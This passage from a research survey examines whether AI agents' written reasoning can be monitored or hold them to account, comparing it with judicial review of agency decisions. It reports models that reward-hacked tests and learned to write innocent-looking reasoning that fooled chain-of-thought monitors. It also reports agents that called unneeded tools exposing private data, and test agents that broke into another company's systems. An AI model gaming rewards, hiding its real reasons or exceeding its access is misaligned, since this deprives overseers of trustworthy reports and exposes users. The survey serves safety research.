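Here X is the prompt, Z is the reasoning, and Y is the property the monitor is looking for, such as cheating. The mutual information I(Y; Z | X) measures how much the reasoning reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows the prompt. If it is zero, reading the reasoning adds nothing. If it is 0.02 in natural-logarithm units, reading it can raise accuracy by at most 20 percentage points.

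The same analysis implies that when Y is a property of the action, an ideal monitor that reads the action does at least as well as one that reads the reasoning. But real monitors are not ideal, and a sentence such as "I'll just make the tests pass" is much easier to interpret than 300 lines of code. The analysis doesn't settle questions about the agent's motives, as with the $10 credit, because the action alone may not contain the answer.

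Unlike the ideal monitor, a real one can also wrongly predict the action from the reasoning, or predict it correctly but misjudge it. A monitor that correctly predicts a $480 refund but has no price list would make the second mistake.

### How training can spoil the evidence

If training rewards reasoning that a monitor approves of, a model can earn the reward either by behaving well or by misbehaving and writing reasoning that looks innocent. A 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI drew attention to this danger, and Anwar and colleagues built a similar experiment with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B.

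The model had to write short programs and was shown two tests that each program had to pass, while the researchers held back a third. It could solve the problem properly or cheat by writing the two expected answers directly into the program. The researchers first trained it on a few examples of cheating so that it would try both approaches. In one version of the main training, the model earned one reward for passing the two visible tests and a second reward when a monitor found no sign of cheating in its reasoning.

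This seemed to work at first, and the model cheated less for about 400 training steps. Then it learned to fool the monitor and went back to cheating. Anyone who read only the monitor's reports would have thought the problem was solved.

In two other tasks, the reasoning became misleading even when the monitor played no part in training. One used hard maths problems with a faulty grader that accepted any negative number. The model learned to write plausible working, including correct intermediate steps, and then give a negative answer. Adding the monitor's reward slowed the spread of cheating but made the monitor even less accurate.

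Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, examined this second effect more closely. They trained three models on three tasks with rewards that contradicted the instructions, and no monitor influenced the training. In one task, the prompt set a word limit but the reward favoured answers that exceeded it. In another, the model judged pairs of answers that people had rated equally, and was rewarded for preferring the one from Google's Gemini. The third task rewarded programs that passed some tests but not all.

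By the end of training, the models cheated in 87% of runs on average. A monitor that read their reasoning flagged only 18% of those runs. Some answers were three times the length limit, while the reasoning discussed how to stay within it. A stronger monitor helped only a little, because the reasoning often contained no sign of the cheating. Yan and Hewitt attribute this to models reasoning mainly about what the prompt asks for, even as training pushes their answers towards whatever earns the reward.

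They also tested a remedy. They gave another language model examples of answers with their rewards, and had it describe what seemed to earn a high reward. They then retrained the original model with this description in half of its prompts, so that it learned to mention the real goal even when the description was absent. The monitor now flagged 85% of the cheating runs. The models still cheated in 79% of runs, so the remedy mostly made the cheating visible without stopping it.

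It also produced more false alarms. On the judging task, correctly trained models began to reason that they should score the two answers equally regardless of quality, which the monitor flagged as suspicious. One of Yan and Hewitt's measures accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. It multiplies the share of runs that the monitor flags when models were trained on the faulty reward by the share that it doesn't flag when they were trained on the correct one. A monitor that flagged everything would score 0. The average score rose from 0.17 to 0.59, but the monitor still made many errors.

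Anwar and colleagues tried a different remedy, an extra reward for reasoning that makes the model's own answer predictable. For each prompt x, the model produces 16 chains of thought. If one of them, z, leads to answer o, its score is based on:

log π(o | z, x) − log [(1/16) Σ π(o | zₖ, x)], summing over all 16 chains of thought

If the answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and an average probability of 0.2 across the 16, the result is log 4, or about 1.4. If the reasoning makes no difference to the answer, the result is 0. With this reward added to the other two, the model stopped cheating on the programming task and never started cheating on the maths. On the third task, translating theorems into formal code, it cheated less but did not stop.

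This reward also trains the model on its reasoning text, so a rule against all such training would be too broad. Rewarding reasoning that a monitor approves of encourages concealment, but this seems to be discouraged when the reward is for reasoning that predicts the answer. Models can still game the second kind of reward. When the researchers told a larger model that the grader valued predictable answers, the share of responses that stated the answer at least twice in the reasoning rose from 4% to 55%. However, a judge model found deliberate gaming in only about 1% of responses.

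Developers can also put training pressure on reasoning text by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses Anthropic's disclosure that a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during the training of its Mythos model. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and it went unnoticed for a long time. It makes these models' reasoning somewhat weaker evidence, though it doesn't prove that any of them learned to hide anything.

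### Reasons recorded before the action

An agent that explains itself only after a complaint can tailor its reason to the complaint. In *The Intent Declaration Primitive (IDP) for Agentic AI Systems*, Sato (2026) proposes that before each action, an agent submit a structured statement of its goal, the basis for its reasoning and its confidence. The action can run only after a control program writes the statement to a log designed to reveal tampering.

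The document is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. It has no official standing. Such drafts expire after six months, and this one expires in December 2026. According to their boilerplate, they are suitable to cite only as "work in progress".

Recording a reason early prevents anyone from rewriting it later, provided the log is secure. The draft defines three levels of protection. At the lowest, the application manages the key that signs the records, so somebody who controls the application may be able to forge them. At the next, a separate process holds the key and the agent's code can't reach it.

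Recording a reason before acting doesn't make it true. If the shop's agent declares "item arrived damaged" at 2:00 and pays the refund at 2:01, the log shows only that the agent gave this reason before paying. After each action, the control program compares what the agent did with what it declared and escalates any mismatch to a person. But an agent that declares a $480 refund and pays $480 passes this comparison even if the item wasn't damaged.

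The declarations are not purely advisory, because Sato also lets the access rules use them. If a rule is more lenient towards an agent following a direct human instruction than towards one acting on its own inference, an agent could gain permission by claiming to have such an instruction. Zhu and Wang's gate avoids this by never letting an explanation loosen a decision. Sato's rules can also use safer information, such as the number of earlier refusals in the session, which the control program counts from its own log.

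### Acting on advice in time

This approach offers only a weak guarantee because advice blocks nothing unless a reviewer acts on it in time. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Davies and Bearman recount that OpenAI has said its chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught the activity if it had been running. Even then, a person or another system would have had to respond to stop the agents.

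The response can be slow even when the monitor is quite accurate. Suppose the shop's agent issues 10,000 refunds a day, 10 of them improper, and the monitor catches 85% of the improper ones but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Staff would receive about 508 alerts a day, of which 8 or 9 would be genuine. Reading them at two minutes each would take nearly 17 hours, and many of the refunds would have gone out by then.

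The shop could hold every refund until the monitor finishes reading, and keep holding the flagged ones until a staff member decides. With this gate, advice would no longer arrive too late, but honest customers would face delays, including about 500 a day whose refunds the monitor flagged by mistake. The agent's reason would still be advisory, like a note a manager reads before approving a refund. If the agent's reasoning mentioned only a damaged item, the monitor might find nothing wrong, and the $480 refund would go out after a short wait.

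## Reasons that bind through later review in law

Even after the $480 refund has gone out, somebody can examine the agent's reason and try to get the money back. Courts review the decisions of United States government agencies in much the same way. Agencies usually act without asking a court first, but people harmed by a decision can later ask a court to set it aside. The agency's stated reason doesn't stop it from acting, but may later determine whether a court upholds the decision.

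### The Chenery rule

In the leading case, the managers of a utility holding company bought some of its preferred shares while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was considering their plans to reorganise it. Under one plan, those shares would have become more than 10% of the new company's common stock. The SEC found no fraud, but it refused to let the managers convert the shares because it believed that courts had long barred managers from such trading. In 1943 the Supreme Court held that courts had established no such principle, so the SEC's order could not stand on that ground.

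The SEC reconsidered and reached the same result for a different reason. It concluded from its experience of reorganisations that such purchases created conflicts of interest that made the managers' proposal inconsistent with the governing statute. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld this second order in *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1947). The opinion restates the rule from the first case, that a court must judge an agency's action "solely by the grounds invoked by the agency". If those grounds are inadequate, the court can't substitute better ones, because Congress gave the decision to the agency. The agency must also state its grounds clearly enough that the court doesn't have to guess at them.

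The two rulings are nearly a real example of the test for a binding justification. The SEC reached the same result both times but gave a different reason the second time, and the verdict changed. A gate, however, would have given its verdict before the order took effect.

The two rulings also show the rule's main limit. An agency that loses because it gave a bad reason can often decide again, reach the same result and give a better reason. The managers won in 1943 but still did not get the shares they wanted.

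The law doesn't hold everyone to their stated reasons in this way. Stack (2007), in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, notes that the Supreme Court regularly upholds statutes on grounds Congress never gave, and that an appeals court may affirm a judgment even if the lower court's reasoning was wrong. Agencies are a closer match for an AI agent, which also exercises delegated authority.

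### Reasons supplied later

In September 2017, the Department of Homeland Security ended DACA, a programme that gave some people who had come to the country as children protection from deportation and eligibility for benefits such as work authorisation. Acting Secretary Duke gave one reason, that the programme was unlawful. After a court invited a fuller explanation, her successor, Secretary Nielsen, left the decision in place and issued a memo with three reasons, two of them new: the programme's legality was at least doubtful, and there were policy grounds for ending it.

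In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to consider the new reasons because Nielsen had chosen to defend the old decision instead of making a new one. She could elaborate on Duke's reason but not add to it. To rely on new reasons, the department had to make a new decision and follow the procedures required for one. The government objected that this would be a useless formality. The majority answered that people need a chance to respond to the real grounds in time, and that courts would otherwise have to review reasons that kept changing. The new reasons came too late, even though they came from the head of the department and not its lawyers.

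Duke's original reason was then not enough on its own. The legal finding she relied on concerned the benefits, and she gave no reason for also ending protection from deportation. She also failed to consider how much people had relied on the programme when they enrolled in degrees or started businesses.

The $480 refund has a similar gap. "Item arrived damaged" supports returning the $80 price, but not the other $400. A reviewer who held the agent to its note would need only the order record to find the fault. If the agent could add reasons afterwards, it might claim that the $400 was compensation for the customer's wasted time. Logs like the one Sato proposes are useful here because the reviewer needs to know which reason the agent gave before it paid.

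### A contrived reason

A reason can be prompt and well supported without being the real one. In 2018 the Secretary of Commerce decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. His stated reason was that the Department of Justice had asked for the data to help enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters.

Internal documents pointed to a different history, which the U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) recounts. The Secretary had started work on the question about a week after taking office, with no sign that he was considering voting rights. His policy director saw it as his job to "find the best rationale". The director first approached the Department of Homeland Security and the Justice Department's immigration-review office, neither of which enforces the Voting Rights Act. The Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, which does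 enforce it, became interested only after the Secretary personally contacted the Attorney General. The Justice Department's eventual request drew heavily on contributions from Commerce staff. The Court concluded that the only stated reason seemed contrived, and it sent the decision back to the Commerce Department.

The ruling does not create a general rule that official reasons must be faithful. The Court found that, apart from the pretext, the evidence could support the Secretary's choice. It accepted that officials may arrive with a preferred policy, look for legal support and have motives they don't state. Courts normally look into an official's mental processes only when there is strong evidence of bad faith. Justice Thomas, dissenting in part, wrote that the Court had never struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted the agency's sincerity.

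Judicial review mostly tests whether the stated reason is good enough, and only rarely whether it is the real one. Benzmüller and Lomfeld's governor, which searches for a justification after an opaque system has proposed an action, would often satisfy the ordinary standard. A reviewer needs evidence beyond the stated reason to show that it was contrived. In the census case, the two sides had agreed to add more than 12,000 pages of internal material to the record. An AI agent's chain of thought might provide similar evidence, but it too may omit the real grounds.

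The government was free to try again, as the SEC had been, but that freedom is of little use to an agency that has run out of time. SCOTUSblog reported that the government had told the Court it needed to finalise the census form by the end of June, and the ruling came on 27 June. The census went ahead without the question.

### What one reason commits the next decision to

A reason can limit later decisions as well as be used to review the one it supports. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argues this in the "Giving Reasons" section of *Thinking Like a Lawyer* (Schauer, 2009). He observes that a reason is nearly always more general than the decision it supports. Someone who carries an umbrella because rain is forecast implies that they would carry one whenever rain is forecast. A court that gives a reason therefore announces something like a rule. Other people reasonably rely on it,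 so the court takes on a commitment similar to a promise.

The commitment is only presumptive, because a court may point to a relevant difference in the next case, or other reasons may outweigh the first. But a court that keeps ignoring its own stated reason can be accused of never having taken it seriously. Schauer also thinks the commitment has a drawback, since a broader reason leaves the court less freedom later. This helps explain why the law lets juries and busy trial judges decide many things without giving reasons.

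Schauer accepts that many judicial opinions don't report how the judge reached the result. The written reasons still commit the court, because people rely on them. Similarly, an automated system's stated reason could guide later decisions even if that reason played no part in producing the first one.

Suppose the shop accepts returns for 30 days after purchase but lets its agent make exceptions. On Monday, a customer returns headphones on day 33. The courier delivered them a week late, so the agent pays the refund and writes "accepted because late delivery cut into the return period". On Tuesday, another customer returns a speaker on day 34. It also arrived a week late, but the agent refuses and writes "outside the return period". Each note looks acceptable alone, but Monday's reason also applies to Tuesday's customer, so the agent has treated like cases differently.

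If C is the condition in Monday's reason, the agent has committed itself to:

C(x) → refund x, unless a relevant difference or a stronger reason applies

C is true of both cases, so on Tuesday the agent should pay, explain what justifies a different result, or openly abandon Monday's reason for future customers too.

A language model has no access to the reasons it gave in earlier conversations unless other software supplies them. The shop would need to store past reasons as conditions that a program can test, and every running copy of the agent would have to check them before deciding. A gate could then hold any refusal that conflicts with an earlier reason, so a reason that blocked nothing when it was given on Monday would be binding on Tuesday.

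Deciding which differences count is hard, because the agent could always find one, such as the colour of the product. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* lists the question of when two cases are the same among the main philosophical problems of precedent. The shop could specify in advance which features matter, but that would require much of the rule-writing that discretion was meant to avoid.

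A reason can also suit one case but make a bad rule. *Judges as Rulemakers* (Sherwin, 2006) warns that the facts in front of a judge can seem more typical of future cases than they are. An agent could be manipulated, too. If a customer talks it into writing "refunded because the customer was unhappy", a system that treats like cases alike would have to refund every unhappy customer. The shop would need a way to overrule bad reasons before the system applies them to later cases.

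### Duties that already reach automated decisions

Some laws already require reasons when software makes the decision. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives applicants who are refused credit a right to the specific reasons. The statute has no exception for lenders that use automated systems, so this right applies even when a lender can't work out why its model rejected someone.

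The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU's highest court interpreted this right in case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because she failed an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, but her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a blog post on the case.

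According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the ruling, the company's explanation must let the customer understand which of her data the system used and how. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because she couldn't be expected to follow it. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result may help. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests. National law can't automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is involved.

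The judgment, as quoted in datenschutz-notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, requires an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied". A plausible account of some other procedure would not be enough, so in this respect the judgment demands more than ordinary review of American agencies. But it concerns access to information, which helps the customer challenge the refusal, whereas under the Chenery rule a court can set aside the decision itself because the agency's reason was bad.

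Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in certain decisions and of the main elements of the decision. It covers only listed uses, such as assessing people's creditworthiness, so a decision about an ordinary refund would fall outside it. Article 86 was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU amended the Act's timetable for high-risk systems that year, so that date may no longer hold.

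### Proposals for legally valid justifications

An accurate description of how a system reached a decision may not justify the decision. The explanation "The model scored your postcode poorly" could be accurate and still describe unlawful discrimination. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, has therefore argued that AI systems should be justifiable as well as explainable, meaning that the people affected should get reasons that are acceptable under their community's rules.

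*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Hadfield co-wrote, covers the broader project of building law into AI systems. One approach is for systems to follow the rules that would apply to a person doing the same thing, whether or not those rules legally apply to the system. A system marketing a product, for example, would not make fraudulent claims. Another approach is to adapt lawyers' methods of interpreting rules and reasoning from earlier cases. Some researchers are already building collections of past decisions to guide later ones, which is close to what the shop would need for its two late returns.

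Kolt and colleagues leave open how strictly a system must comply and who enforces compliance. Compliance could be probable or formally guaranteed, and technical controls or legal sanctions could enforce it. They describe law as a minimum standard for good behaviour, not a substitute for regulating the companies that build AI. They accept that AI systems can't yet reliably make the complex moral judgments that reasoning from precedent requires. A system trained to produce legally valid reasons might therefore become good at writing those reasons before it can follow them reliably.

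### How far the analogy holds

Later review can repair some harm and deter further harm. If the shop wrongly refuses an $80 refund, it can pay the money next month. Officials who expect a court to read their reasons also have a reason to decide carefully in the first place. An AI agent has no career or budget to protect, so deterrence has to work through the company that runs it. That could be quite effective, because one successful complaint might lead the shop to correct the rule for every copy of its agent at once.

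Software also needs much less time and effort to decide again than an agency does. The SEC had to re-examine the whole problem, and four years passed between the Supreme Court's two rulings. A language model can write a new reason for the same refusal in seconds. Unless the shop limits repeat attempts or sends the case to somebody else, its agent could keep producing reasons until one passed review.

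Later review can't undo some actions. If a company's agent publishes a customer's medical records, a court can order the company to pay compensation, but it can't make the records private again. For such actions, the company needs a check that runs before the agent acts.

Review also depends on someone bringing the case. Many customers who are wrongly denied an $80 refund won't complain, and one who receives $480 for $80 headphones has every reason to keep quiet. The shop could audit refunds at random instead of waiting for complaints, but if 10 of its 10,000 daily refunds are improper and staff check 100 a day, they will find an improper one about once every ten days.

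## Whether stated reasons govern what the system does

Anyone who reviews a refund by reading the agent's note assumes that the note's reasoning influenced the payment. Some experiments test whether different written reasoning would have led to a different action. Others test whether the written reasoning mentions everything that influenced the action. The results are fairly encouraging on the first question and much less so on the second.

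### Two separate properties

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, give each question a formal version. P is the prompt, C is the chain of thought, and A is the answer or action:

Necessity: changing C changes A

Completeness: I(P; A | C) ≈ 0

The mutual information in the second line is close to zero, so someone who has read the reasoning would learn almost nothing more about the answer from the prompt.

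An agent's action can depend on its stated reasoning even when that reasoning leaves out something that affected the action. Suppose a customer threatens a shop with a bad review, and the shop's AI agent writes "the item arrived damaged, so I'll compensate the customer" and pays $480. If somebody replaced that text with "no damage, so no refund", the agent would pay nothing, so the payment depends on the text. But without the threat, the agent would have written the same sentence and paid $80. The threat raised the payment by $400, and the text doesn't mention the threat.

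Reasoning can pass both tests even when the prompt has distorted it. If the threat had led the agent to write "the headphones cost $480", the payment would follow entirely from the text, and the prompt would add nothing to it. The formula detects only influence that bypasses the reasoning, so it would miss this distortion.

Masks, policy gates and gates that check claims against trusted facts can block actions even if the agent doesn't follow its stated rules or report its real reasons. A shop that puts its refund rules only in the agent's instructions depends on the agent to follow them. Monitors looking for bad motives need the agent to report its real reasons, as do customers who want to dispute the real grounds for a refusal.

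### Poker players and their own rules

Poker is useful for testing the first question because a simple rule can supply a reference action for every decision. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) had language models play Texas Hold'em at simulated tables. The rule compares *equity*, the player's chance of winning the hand, with *pot odds*, the share of the final pot that the player must pay to stay in. A program estimated equity from 500 simulations.

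Wang splits the path from reasoning to action into two steps. The agent's stated decision may not follow from its reasoning, and its action may not match that decision.

The second step was very reliable. Agents wrote their reasoning, then a tagged line such as "DECISION: raise", then the action in a machine-readable format. The action contradicted the tag in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The DeepSeek figure covers only the 62% of its responses that contained a readable tag.

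The same behaviour looked far worse when measured by a program that searched the free text for phrases such as "should raise". The program flagged contradictions in 26.4% of cases for Haiku and 22.0% for Flash-Lite, but most of these were its own mistakes. When a player mentioned two actions, as in "I could call here, but raising is stronger", the program often picked the wrong one. A gate that extracted claims from an agent's prose would have the same problem, which is a good reason to put the claims in fixed fields.

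The first step was weaker. To examine it, Wang had Haiku write four labelled lines at each turn: its estimate of its equity, the pot odds, the rule and its decision. The rule was:

- equity < pot odds → fold
- equity > pot odds + 0.05 → raise
- otherwise → call

In one hand, the agent put its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167 (for example, calling 20 chips into a pot of 100 gives 20/120, or about 0.167). The threshold for raising was 0.05 above the pot odds, or 0.217, and the agent's equity was well above that. The agent had the right numbers and copied out the rule correctly, but it announced a call instead of a raise, explaining that its hand had only marginal strength.

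Haiku departed from the reference action in 731 of 1,928 decisions. Wang could classify 653 of these errors. In 37.8% of them, the agent had badly misjudged its equity, and another 28.8% were close calls. The remaining 218 (33.4%) were misapplications like the one above. All but one of these were cautious errors, in which the agent called, checked or folded when its own rule required a raise. If the agent just couldn't compare two numbers, it would have made mistakes in both directions.

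The agent gave the rule as the basis for its decision, but something else determined what it did. Caution may still have been good poker at times, because the rule doesn't account for how the opponents have been betting.

Wang then told the agent to apply the rule mechanically, without adding caveats about the quality of its hand. In a direct comparison, misapplications fell from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%, and agreement with the reference action rose from 60.6% to 68.8%. Of the remaining misapplications, 96.4% were still cautious. DeepSeek-Reasoner misapplied the rule in only 3.1% of decisions, compared with 11.3% for Haiku in the original test. Most of its errors came from poor equity estimates.

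Giving agents the rule without asking them to show their working did not reliably help. Flash-Lite matched the reference action 49.3% of the time when its prompt included a version of the rule, the lowest rate among four prompts. It did better with prompts that didn't mention the rule. For example, it matched 60.4% of the time when told only to play in a tight, aggressive style.

The close match between tags and actions also doesn't show what caused what. An agent that chose to raise before it began reasoning, then wrote a matching tag, would score just as well. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a study from the same year that examined models' internal activity and found similar behavior, with some models settling on an answer early and continuing to write reasoning.

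### Swapping the reasoning

To find out whether reasoning causes an action, an experimenter has to change the reasoning and see whether the action changes. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes how Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models in 2023 by cutting the reasoning short, inserting mistakes and paraphrasing it. The effect on the final answer varied considerably from task to task.

In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) ran a similar test on agents that have to track a changing situation. The agent manages three log files and a report, each either locked or unlocked. It must move the unlocked log files to an archive and never touch a locked file. Occasionally, a background program locks or unlocks a file and announces which file changed, but not whether it is now locked. The agent can always work out the file's current state from the history, which stays in its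 prompt.

Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, broke the rule much less often when they reasoned before each command. Without reasoning, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file involved a locked one. This fell to 1.4–2.3% with reasoning, depending on how much earlier text stayed in the prompt. For Qwen3.5-9B, the rate fell from 15.2% to 3.4–4.8%.

The improvement depended on the content of the reasoning, which had to connect the facts to a permitted command. In a separate test on 400 saved decisions per model, Qwen3-8B's own reasoning reduced the violation rate from 49% to 6%. Filling the same space with dots left it at 47%. An accurate table of every file's location and lock reduced it only to 32%, because the model often moved files that the table listed as locked.

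The main test used pairs of histories that differed only in whether one log file started out locked. The model reasoned about each version separately and was then given the reasoning it had written for the other version. With the locked history, it would leave the file alone if it acted on the history, but move the file if it acted on the swapped reasoning.

| How often the agent moved the locked file | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
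|---|---|---|
| **Lock never changed** | 114 pairs | 104 pairs |
| No reasoning | 4 | 9 |
| Its own reasoning | 0 | 0 |
| Reasoning for the unlocked version | 43 | 41 |
| **Lock switched once before the decision** | 122 pairs | 303 pairs |
| No reasoning | 17 | 98 |
| Its own reasoning | 4 | 7 |
| Reasoning for the unlocked version | 39 | 12 |

When the reasoning was swapped but the lock stayed the same, both models followed the swapped reasoning even though it contradicted the evidence in their prompts. They moved the locked file almost as often as the unlocked one with the same reasoning (45 and 41 times). This is strong evidence that the written reasoning caused the action.

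When the lock had switched once, swapping the reasoning still redirected Qwen3-8B but made little difference to Qwen3.5-9B. Qwen3.5-9B may still have followed its reasoning, since the two sets led to such similar behaviour that swapping them was unlikely to have a large effect. Reasoning written for the unlocked version led to 12 moves whichever history it was paired with, and reasoning for the locked version led to 7.

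In another variation, the researchers edited only the sentences that stated whether the file was locked. This changed the agent's move in just one pair. The agent seems to have acted on its conclusion and plan rather than on the stated facts. Similarly, the poker agents nearly always carried out their stated decision, even when it didn't follow from their stated premises. A reviewer who checks an agent's premises may therefore be checking the part of its reasoning that has less influence on its actions.

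*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (2026) similarly reports that agents in simple grid worlds, when forced to act partway through their reasoning, followed reasoning transplanted from other decisions. It also found that some failures may come from how agents turn information into an action, rather than from missing information.

Old reasons can mislead an agent too. Mouseli and Moayedi tested cases in which an earlier note correctly recorded that a file was unlocked, but the background program then locked it. With the note in its prompt and no fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the newly locked file in 31 of 75 cases, compared with 10 when the note was absent. Fresh reasoning reduced the 31 to 21, which is still far from safe. A shop that stores its agent's past reasons to keep later decisions consistent would run the same risk whenever the facts had changed.

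An agent that acts on whatever its reasoning concludes is also open to attack, because anyone who can alter the reasoning can choose the action. Mouseli and Moayedi altered agents' reasoning, and the agents broke the rule in more than a third of cases.

### Stating the request before acting

Some designers hope that an agent will stay within bounds if it has to say what it is doing before it acts. *OVERACT* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this idea on agents with access to private data. A user might ask a banking agent for their current account balance, which requires one tool call, but agents often also look up recent transactions, savings and card details.

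The benchmark has 720 requests in eight areas such as banking, healthcare and travel. For each request, people identified the smallest set of tools that would satisfy it on a literal reading. The main measure is:

scope ratio = number of tools called / number of tools needed

A ratio of 1 means that the agent called the right number of tools, though not necessarily the right ones, so the researchers also counted how many of the needed tools it called. They tested seven models, with these average results:

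| Instruction to the agent | Scope ratio | Needed tools called |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.72 | 93% |
| State what the user is asking for, then do only that | 1.74 | 96% |
| Do only what the user explicitly requested | 1.42 | 89% |
| Access only the minimum data necessary | 1.18 | 86% |
| Ask a question if the request is ambiguous | 1.09 | 74% |
| Use only the tools on this list | 0.96 | 95% |

Having agents state the request first barely changed the average ratio. The slight increase came from one model, DeepSeek-v3, which had been calling too few tools and now called more, including more of the ones it needed. For the other six models, the ratio fell only from about 1.82 to 1.75, so an agent can evidently describe a request correctly and still go beyond it.

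The list of permitted tools worked far better than stated reasons, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the list in effect gave the agent the answer: it contained exactly the tools that the benchmark counted as correct. Adding unnecessary tools to the list increased the agents' excess calls roughly in proportion. The list was also only an instruction in the prompt, which the agents could disobey but seldom did. A gate with the same list would have blocked every call outside it.

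The benchmark's definition of excess is also strict. It treats "give me an update on my finances" as a request for one account balance, an answer many users would find unhelpful. People who judged 340 of the excess calls considered 71.2% unwanted, 11.8% wanted, and the rest neutral.

Zhang and colleagues then required agents to justify each planned call by pointing to words in the request. On the less specific requests, this alone increased the scope ratio from 2.28 to 2.42, and unnecessary calls exposed 9% more private data. The researchers suggest that the models treated their own justifications as permission to proceed. Telling the agents to remove unjustified calls, without requiring written justifications, cut the unnecessary exposure by 36%. Doing both cut it by 43%, but the agents also missed more of the tools they needed.

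One failure shows why justification alone was so weak. A user asked for the latest on their social media, and the agent planned five calls. It removed one and defended the other four. It justified the account settings call, for example, by claiming that "my social media" includes settings. An agent that judges its own reasons can nearly always find wording in a vague request to support what it already planned.

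### What the reasoning leaves out

To test whether a model's reasoning mentions everything that influenced its answer, researchers usually introduce a known influence and check whether it appears in the reasoning. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to their prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The models' answers shifted towards the bias, but their reasoning didn't mention it.

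*Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Chen et al., Anthropic, 2025) applied the method to models trained to reason at length, inserting six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that did not acknowledge the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that did, so length and detail are poor signs of honesty.

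Young repeated the experiment in 2026 with 12 *open-weight* models, whose parameters anyone can download. The experiment used 498 questions and 41,832 runs, and a hint changed the answer in 10,276 runs. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's training method and family predicted its rate better than its size did.

The type of hint mattered too. On average, models acknowledged 53.9% of hints that appealed to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user, but only 35.5% of "consistency" hints. In another study that Young describes, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints on logic puzzles 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time, so a model that acknowledges one kind of influence may still leave out another.

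The best of these rates are much higher than those of 2025, but they depend on how researchers recognise an acknowledgement. In related work, Young applied three automated methods to the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. On sycophancy hints, two of the methods agreed barely more often than they would by chance. The tests also cover only multiple-choice questions and open-weight models. Closed models released since then may do better or worse. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra less monitorable than its predecessor, so improvement may not be steady.

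Young also compared the reasoning that models wrote before answering with the answers themselves. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the answers, though some of that gap may reflect short answers that explain little. The shop's refund note is more like the answer than the reasoning, because the agent writes it for other people to read. The same would be true of a claim form, so a gate that received only the form could miss an influence that the agent had mentioned in its reasoning.

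### Training reasoning to carry the decision

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) argues that rewarding a model for correct answers doesn't ensure that the answers depend on its reasoning. It proposes additional rewards for reasoning that affects the answer and that others can verify. These rewards need to be designed carefully, because the earlier experiments with monitors showed that a model can learn to write whatever its grader rewards.

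Jia and colleagues keep the rewards the same but change how the model learns from them. Normally, the update after a successful attempt can strengthen any route that led to the answer, including a direct one from the prompt. One of their methods, the *update mask*, prevents the answer's words from drawing directly on the prompt's words while the program calculates the update, so the model learns mainly to reach answers through its reasoning. A second method blocks only the learning signal along the direct route, and a third lets only the reasoning text contribute directly to the update. A fourth disturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt so that relying on it becomes less rewarding.

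Jia and colleagues tested their methods on tasks with tempting shortcuts. In one, an arithmetic problem came with a Stanford professor's guess, which was right three times out of four. In another, the model had to repair a faulty program but could pass the visible tests by writing the expected answers into the code. They report that their methods made shortcuts and cheating more visible in the reasoning, and in some settings made models less likely to follow wrong hints.

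Such progress is hard to measure. A validation test of the measures compared two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. Two kinds of measure ranked the models correctly: how well the reasoning predicted the answer, and how sensitive the answer was to small changes in the prompt and the reasoning. But one measure of necessity, which compares a model's answers with and without access to its reasoning, ranked DeepSeek, the less faithful model, higher.

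These methods also apply only during training. Once the model is in use, its answer can still draw directly on the prompt, though this is less likely after the training. A designer could prevent it by giving the written reasoning to a separate copy of the model that had never seen the prompt and letting that copy choose the action. The customer's threat could then affect the refund only through the written reasoning, though it could still distort what the first copy wrote.

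### Auditing the reasoning before acting

An agent can also check its reasoning before it acts on it. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Before You Commit*, present a system called SAVER that does this in four stages:

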